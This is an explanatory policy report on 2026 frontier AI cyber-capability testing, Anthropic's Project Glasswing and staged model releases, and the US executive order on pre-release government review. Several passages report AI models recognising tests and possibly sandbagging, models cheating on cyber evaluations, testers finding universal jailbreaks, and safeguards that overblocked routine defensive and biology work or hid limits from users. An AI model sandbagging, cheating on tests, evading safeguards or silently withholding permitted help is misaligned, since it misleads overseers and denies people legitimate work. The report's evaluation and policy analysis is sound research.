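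British defenders also want to know when attackers will have a similar model without safeguards. In July 2026 UK AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Using a gap of four to six months, Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The forecast depends on open models keeping up through the latest jumps in ability, and the institute has warned that its measurements of the gap don't predict whether they will.

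### What a count of successes can show

A model that fails a task 20 times in a row may still be able to do it. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20, which equals 5% when p is about 14%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 14%. After ten straight failures, the limit is 26%. For larger numbers of runs, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

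If a model has a 1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. A 20-run test of the same model would produce no successes about 82% of the time. At $168 a run, 100 attempts would cost $16,800, which many criminal groups could afford. To bring their upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, testers would need about 300 runs without a success, which would cost around $50,000. That is affordable for one model on one range, but much less so for a full set of tests on every new release.

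These sums assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, so they may overstate or understate the chance of success. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge it needs will fail for the same reason every time, so 100 attempts may be little better than one. On a defended network, each failed attempt also gives the security team another chance to notice the attack. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can spread the attempts over 100 companies, some of which will have weaker defences than the test did.

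Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the older version in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. Its three successes on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, are better evidence that it had improved.

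By the same arithmetic, 12 successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy above about 78%, with 95% confidence. That result is strong but applies to only one network. If the builders overlooked an unusually easy way in, the model would just find it again in further runs. The institute needs more networks to learn how the model does against company networks in general, and this one took five months to build. Additional runs take much less effort, and UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that reduces the number needed by stopping a test once its estimate is precise enough and continuing where the uncertainty is still high.

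### When a low score misleads

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. It includes writing good instructions, switching off refusals, allowing enough tokens and building scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. If testers do any of this badly, the model fails at tasks it could have done, and a determined attacker may later get better results from it. Running the test more times cannot correct for poor elicitation, so the 14% limit in the example above applies only to the model as those testers set it up.

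The token budget can greatly affect a test's result. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The institute's time-horizon estimates used a limit of 2.5 million, about 3% of what the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used on Zero Energy. With that limit on Zero Energy, the institute would almost certainly have recorded 12 failures instead of 12 successes. Its research found that raising computing limits changes both a model's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. A government that compares this year's model with last year's therefore needs to know whether both models had the same budget.

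The institute treats its Zero Energy results as a minimum because it expects that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. It did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. They might act more cautiously than usual or perform below their ability (sandbagging). Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The Austrian site news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei* reports possible signs of such suspicion in up to 43% of automated behaviour checks. Suspicion doesn't prove that the model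 changed its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

The signs of a test are difficult to hide. When UK AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform, the agent named the institute and identified one of the human operators, despite countermeasures. The institute has also evaluated ten methods of catching sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

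Recognising a test does much less to undermine a high score, because a model can hold back an ability but can't break into a network by pretending. It can, however, cheat by taking a shortcut that the testers didn't intend, and in July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model succeeded, but a Zero Energy run can produce tens of millions of tokens, far more than anyone can read closely. The institute has built software that helps evaluators find the parts worth checking.

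### Biology, chemistry and safeguards

The institute publishes less detail about its tests in biology and chemistry, where a precise account could help someone do harm. Its main public findings date from December 2025. By then, AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously do, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The laboratory finding is more important because a lack of practical skill is a large part of what stops a novice, and studying novices at work comes much closer to measuring uplift than testing a model's knowledge does.

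In October 2026 the institute published two studies of specialised biological models. One examined open-weight protein models, whose developers can try to make them safer by removing dangerous data before training. UK AISI found this filtering effective and selective, but its effect may not last if a user trains the model further, which anyone who downloads the weights can do. The other tested whether coding agents can rebuild a published biological tool from limited information. Some developers let only approved researchers use such tools, but this restriction achieves much less if an agent can recreate the tool from the paper that describes it.

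To test safeguards, the institute's testers act as attackers and measure how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tried, and protection varied between companies.

Several hours of expert work is enough to discourage a casual user but is a minor obstacle for a criminal group or a state. People can also share jailbreaks, so only the first attacker has to do the work. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software can find jailbreaks, the hours a human expert needs become a less reliable measure of protection.

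### Washington asks to go first

This testing depends on access to the models, most of which come from American companies. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before American partners got access. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

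Anthropic had already withheld one model from UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Mint interprets it as compliance with the White House request, but Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations.

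OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that month. If the American policy covered every frontier model, either US agencies had finished with Astra first or officials had applied the policy inconsistently. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the request also covered these models, but neither company confirmed to ITPro that it had withheld them.

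The American request had a reasonable security argument. A model that can break into networks is most dangerous before defenders have prepared for it, and wider early access raises the risk of theft. But the same reasoning applies to British networks, which attackers can reach just as easily. The request also put the American centre ahead of the much better-funded British testers. If a company releases a model only a few weeks after finishing it, the second government to test it could have almost no time. British officials suspected a commercial motive too, and told the Financial Times that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

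The White House soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November the institute tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them. By December it had published the Zero Energy results for OpenAI's two Astra models.

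Narayan did not promise that this access would last. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the minister said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The September request showed that even a developer willing to share a model may come under pressure from its own government to withhold it.

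## Claude Mythos Preview and release to trusted partners first

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from public release in April 2026 because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking skills. It gave the model to selected organisations instead, so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic made this decision itself. It had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, and it offered to help governments assess the risks, but no American law required it to wait for government approval.

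### What the model could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's own developers, within a few weeks. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

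In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and rejects the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. But Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in code between the two versions can hardly explain such a large gap. Still, Anthropic accepts that public models can find large numbers of flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them, which would fit with it being the first model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated attacks.

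### Who got it

Anthropic named the programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic asked them to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected the work to include searching source code for flaws, testing finished programs without the source code, securing individual machines and trying to break into systems to test their defences.

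Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

About 150 more organisations joined on 2 June, and each had to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* reports that the new members included NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that OpenAI was vetting defenders for its own models in a similar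 way. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 too.

### Found, reported and fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of all these vulnerabilities are rated critical or high severity.

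The larger number is less reliable than it looks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) explains that it comes from 33 reports in a survey of some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because partners with little to report had less reason to answer the survey.

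The figure is also a count of flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Fixes are easiest to follow in open-source software, where Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, including 3,225 that the outside firms had not reviewed. Maintainers had patched 629, about 12% of the flaws reported to them and less than 2% of the candidates.

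Some of this gap will close with time. Anthropic was still sending out reports at the end of October, and it can miss a patch that a maintainer releases without an announcement. But there are also too few people to write patches. Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that in May, maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already asking it to send reports more slowly so that they had more time to write patches. Organisations that own their code can patch flaws much faster. Business customers using a public Claude model patched more than 2,100 in three weeks that spring.

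*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's ledger of findings nearly five months after the launch and found other problems in the data. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. Maintainers or other researchers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but Garrity could find only 202 in the ledger. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding flaws, and mainly criticizes how few of them reached a maintainer and how poorly the published figures matched.

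In October, after six months of the project, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This assessment is somewhat credible because the company had good reason to call the project a success.

### How a head start is supposed to work

The argument for releasing Mythos Preview to trusted partners first is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a similarly capable model and find them. Anthropic expected other developers to build such models before long, and some of them might release theirs without good safeguards.

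To illustrate what this head start could be worth, suppose that a patch for a flaw exists on day zero and that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. The share still exposed after t days is then (1/2)^(t/30), which gives 50% after 30 days, 25% after 60 and 12.5% after 90. Attackers who get a comparable model on day 90 would find one in eight systems still exposed, rather than all of them as on day zero. The first month of the head start protects the most systems, and each later month protects half as many as the month before.

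The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table compares the share of systems still exposed in the basic case and in three less favourable cases. All four cases are illustrative.

| Assumption | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners patch half the remaining systems every 30 days | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| The same, but the patch arrives only on day 60 | 100% | 50% | 6.3% |
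| The same as the basic case, but owners never patch a fifth of the systems | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| Owners patch half the remaining systems every 180 days | 89% | 71% | 50% |

The open-source figures look more like the less favourable rows. By November, most of the 37,966 candidates had not been confirmed by any outside firm, so patching had not begun on those. Once a maintainer publishes a patch, users still have to install it, and in the meantime the patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Exposure is also different from harm. If a million machines had the flaw, 12.5% would be 125,000, and attackers can search for those automatically.

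The length of the head start is also uncertain. GPT-5.5 completed one of UK AISI's ranges within about a month of Mythos Preview doing so. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as the institute estimates, a comparable model that anyone can download was due between August and November 2026. At the end of that period, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

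A leak could end the head start even sooner. By June the programme included more than 200 organisations, and a thief could search any of them for a working login or a list of unfixed flaws. Anthropic guards against one kind of leak by publishing only a cryptographic hash of each unfixed finding, which lets others check the details later without revealing them now. Competitors can also copy an advanced model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says this happens on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts.

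The head start still clearly helped Mozilla, and everyone who installs a Firefox update benefits. A head start helps most when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it and send the fix to its users. It helps much less with software that volunteers maintain or that owners rarely update, and delaying the model's release for longer would not by itself give those volunteers and owners more people to do the work. According to CyberScoop, a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term.

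### Defenders on the outside

A small company benefits from Glasswing when Microsoft or Apple patches a product it uses, but no partner has any reason to scan the code the company wrote itself. Smaller security vendors were also at a disadvantage because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use the model months before their competitors. There is no sign that either company used its position to keep rivals out. But Anthropic, a private developer, was deciding which firms in a market got the best tool, and firms without good contacts there had no obvious way to appeal.

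Foreign defenders got some access in June, but the September release of Mythos 5.1 initially excluded them and UK AISI. Anthropic was working with the US government to add international partners. Nationality is a poor guide to who needs help, though American officials may find it easier to vet American defenders.

Anthropic reduced these drawbacks by giving more people the model's results without direct access to the model. In August it let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users can't steer the model directly. For example, they can't ask it for an exploit. This seems right, though a thief who uploaded stolen code would still get a useful list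 of its flaws. The company also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and in October it began free scans for open-source projects that sign up.

### Fable for the public, Mythos for specialists

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for a public release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but had different safeguards, which Anthropic now considered robust enough. Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to strengthen these safeguards in the month before launch, so the change of mind may have been honest. But Anthropic made both judgements itself and had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

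Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations with Fable, look for sensitive topics in cybersecurity and biology. If one detects such a topic, a weaker Opus model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too broad at first and planned to narrow them later, reasoning that the alternative was to delay everyone's access by weeks or months.

CSO reported that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Some of the blocks were presumably correct, so this figure isn't the rate of wrongly blocked requests. It is also an average across all users, so if security specialists account for less than 5% of sessions, every one of them could have run into a block. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 redirected routine defensive work such as incident response and basic forensics.

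Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, according to Fortune (2026). Hidden limits are a bad way to restrict a model even when they affect little traffic, because a researcher who gets a worse answer may blame the experiment and has no reason to report an error.

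When Fable 5 returned after an 18-day suspension, it had a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5.1, released in September, interrupted the average session in Anthropic's coding tool about 60% less often than the previous safeguards had. Part of the drop came from a policy change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users could now search for vulnerabilities. The model still passed requests for exploits and penetration tests to Opus.

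The restrictions affected biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about health. In August it cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by allowing questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model was therefore still unusable for professional research or drug development. The post illustrates why the boundary is hard to draw with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

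Anthropic reports that in tests on 12 biological targets, nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their target, compared with the 10–15% typical in protein design. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and most proteins that bind fail later. But a laboratory without access to the model has to make and test several times as many designs to get the same number of hits. Still, Anthropic's assessment that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift makes some restriction reasonable.

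### Applying for fuller access

Since 6 October 2026, security teams have been able to apply online to a single Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. The conditions below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

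- Defense Access covers investigating incidents, analysing malware and checking vulnerabilities. Small security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws may qualify, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has permission to test. Only organisations can apply, and the review may take a few weeks.
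- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers and similar infrastructure. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move here automatically for the models they already use.

The programme resolves many of the small firms' complaints, but independent researchers who simulate attacks professionally still can't join the tier meant for that work. Talented newcomers with no record of reporting flaws may not be admitted at all. A foreign grid operator that wants the fullest access has to accept a review involving the American government. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, but in October it was still choosing the members of the lower two tiers itself.

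Anthropic developed a separate Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It enrolled its first participants in August, more than four months after the first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview. By November, vetted organisations in both fields could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic tested how much difference the cyber tiers make by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, five times each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%), almost exactly its success rate without safeguards. Anthropic still blocks Red Team users from a few actions, such as deploying ransomware. For most other attacks, protection at that tier depends on choosing the right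 applicants and noticing quickly when a member, or someone with a stolen login, misuses the model. This is why Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data.

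## The June 2026 US executive order and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 in response to Claude Mythos Preview, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models before other outsiders. It imposes no legal duty on developers, and the White House has not published the detailed rules. But by the end of June, OpenAI had restricted a launch at the government's request, so the order's text alone is a poor guide to officials' influence.

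### What Section 3 provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cyber defence agency, CISA. NIST, which houses the government's AI testing centre, has only a consulting role.

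The departments' first task was to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it.

The second task was a voluntary framework with three steps:

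1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

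In the order's text, the 30-day window ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The partner stage has no time limit, so the public could wait well over 30 days after officials first see a model. The 30 days is also a maximum, so a developer that gives officials a model two days before its partners get it still fits the wording.

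The order doesn't specify what officials should do with the model in that time. They could test it, use it to find flaws in government networks, or both. It sets no passing score, no test of safeguards and no rule for what happens if officials want more time.

The final clause of Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one anyway without a statute, and the order cites none. The clause limits only Section 3, and Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against two Anthropic models. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that feels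 unfairly treated can't sue under it.

Section 2 deals with fixing software flaws, which was the bottleneck in Project Glasswing. It sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches come first. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing its own partners could easily overlook these defenders. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

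### From 90 days to 30

The draft order would have let agencies see a model up to 90 days before release so they could find weaknesses before hackers or foreign states exploited them, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony when some executives were already travelling to Washington. He said the order might threaten America's lead over China.

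Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Officials thought David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, supported the order, but the night before the signing he began warning that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory (The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*).

Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that Musk and Zuckerberg also helped stop the order, along with sympathetic officials in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. Musk called a similar report false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta likewise said Zuckerberg's call with Trump came after that decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026).

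The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). But The Jakarta Post reported that technology companies had also pushed to cut the window to 14 days. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports their argument that 90 days would slow product releases.

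Trump signed the order twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Senior aides had argued that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a Wired article reposted by the University of Georgia. The administration changed little of substance apart from shortening the window. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, likewise describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

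Thirty days looks like a compromise between 90 and 14, and none of these accounts includes an estimate of how long testing takes. The British tests give a rough idea. At GPT-6 Astra's typical pace on Zero Energy, 12 runs would take about three weeks one after another, or about two days all at once, but building the test range took five months. All three windows would therefore be long enough to run an existing test of this kind but too short to build a new one.

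A longer window mostly gives people more time to act on the results. The developer can repair its safeguards, and owners can patch their systems. In the basic case of the earlier patching example, four times as many systems are still exposed after 30 days as after 90. Shortening the window from 90 days therefore probably hurt preparation more than testing.

### What is known of the August framework

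The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Google also attended. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director hosted the meeting and that no single department was in charge of the policy.

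*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Accounts differ on how much the companies had seen beforehand. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading developers had not yet seen any details. Axios later reported that companies had received a draft and sent back changes. At the meeting, they could read the document but not scan or photograph it, so they now rely largely on memory.

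The fullest description comes from people who spoke to Axios after that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework contains the following:

- It covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It clearly defines neither condition.
- It leaves out open models and adds that nothing in it restricts them after release.
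- The government would store the models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the test more relevant because officials see nearly the same model that customers will get. But it leaves less time to fix serious problems, and it is somewhat at odds with the order's reference to models "under development".

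The reported definition also differs from the order's, which bases coverage on cyber capability and doesn't exempt open models. In September, a source put the definition more bluntly to Axios, saying the government in effect tells companies they know when they are making a new frontier model (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). OpenAI can probably apply that standard, but a smaller company whose new model does unexpectedly well on hacking tests would have more trouble.

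The exemption for open models includes Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that open models help security, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said they have a "tremendous role".

The exemption for open models has practical reasons behind it. Chinese developers would probably not submit their models to the NSA, and the government can download and test open models after release. The best open models have also trailed closed ones by some months, so officials will usually have seen similar abilities already. But nobody can recall an open model, and American developers of such models could take part, so exempting them is hard to defend. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* the day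 after the meeting that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then the administration had moved on to a broader agreement on corporate self-policing. Officials discussed that agreement with six developers on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

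Developers have used the review process at least once since August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". CBS News adds that neither the government nor a company has to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place. Other models may therefore have been reviewed without an announcement.

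### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

The clearest public case predates the framework. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans for the model and the model's capabilities. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes this statement and a post in which Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

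OpenAI's wording suggests that it only told officials who the partners were, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 at first, and OpenAI named none of them. If the administration did approve each customer, it was choosing which companies got a commercial advantage.

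OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company accepted that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially if users combined it with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. But OpenAI did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default.

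On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The benefit of this short delay is hard to judge without knowing what the partners found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. GPT-5.6 Sol's later failure on Zero Energy is some evidence that the model was not extremely dangerous, though many real networks have weaker defences.

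The episode also shows how loosely the 30-day limit binds officials. The government's request applied to the partner stage, for which the order sets no limit. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the request left unclear when the review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when the period ends. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Developers should also receive a written explanation and be able to appeal to another authority. These changes would protect beneficial uses better than the order does, because officials would have to justify a longer delay.

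### Can a developer refuse?

Critics object to the voluntary design for opposite reasons. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that in practice they can't decline. It notes that OpenAI accepted the limited launch two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, and infers that other developers took the removal as a threat.

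Critics on both the left and the right hold this view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, describes the order as a de facto licensing regime and cites the same two cases. According to 高, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji calls it "soft compliance" because a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that there was no law, process or oversight.

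Both criticisms can be right, because they apply to different companies. A large developer that sells to the government and fears export controls has strong reasons to agree to a review, whatever the order says, while a company with less to lose can decline. The review therefore probably puts the most pressure on developers that would have cooperated anyway and misses those whose models officials know least about.

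Cairncross defends the looseness on the grounds that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. This is a fair objection to writing technical thresholds into law, since capabilities change within months. It is much weaker against procedural rules, such as a time limit or a right of appeal, which don't go out of date when a new model appears.

### Who sets the standard and who gets in early

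The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outsider could then catch a mistake. A benchmark that is too easy would subject harmless models to review, while one that is too hard or badly run would miss dangerous ones.

The NSA also has an interest in using the models it reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. As a customer, the NSA has reason to stay on good terms with developers, which could make it a more lenient reviewer.

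The Federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Its candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

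The proposal would protect well against technical error and capture by the reviewed firm. It would be a weaker check on the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, because that department would choose the assessors and already funds the proposed centres. An assessor that also reported to Congress would be harder to ignore. The Federation also understates the importance of time, since every day an assessor needs comes out of a window of at most 30 days.

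The choice of trusted partners is even less open. By early August about 100 organisations had access under unpublished criteria, according to De Mooy. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election while its Democratic counterpart does not. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the concern is that outsiders would have no way to find out.

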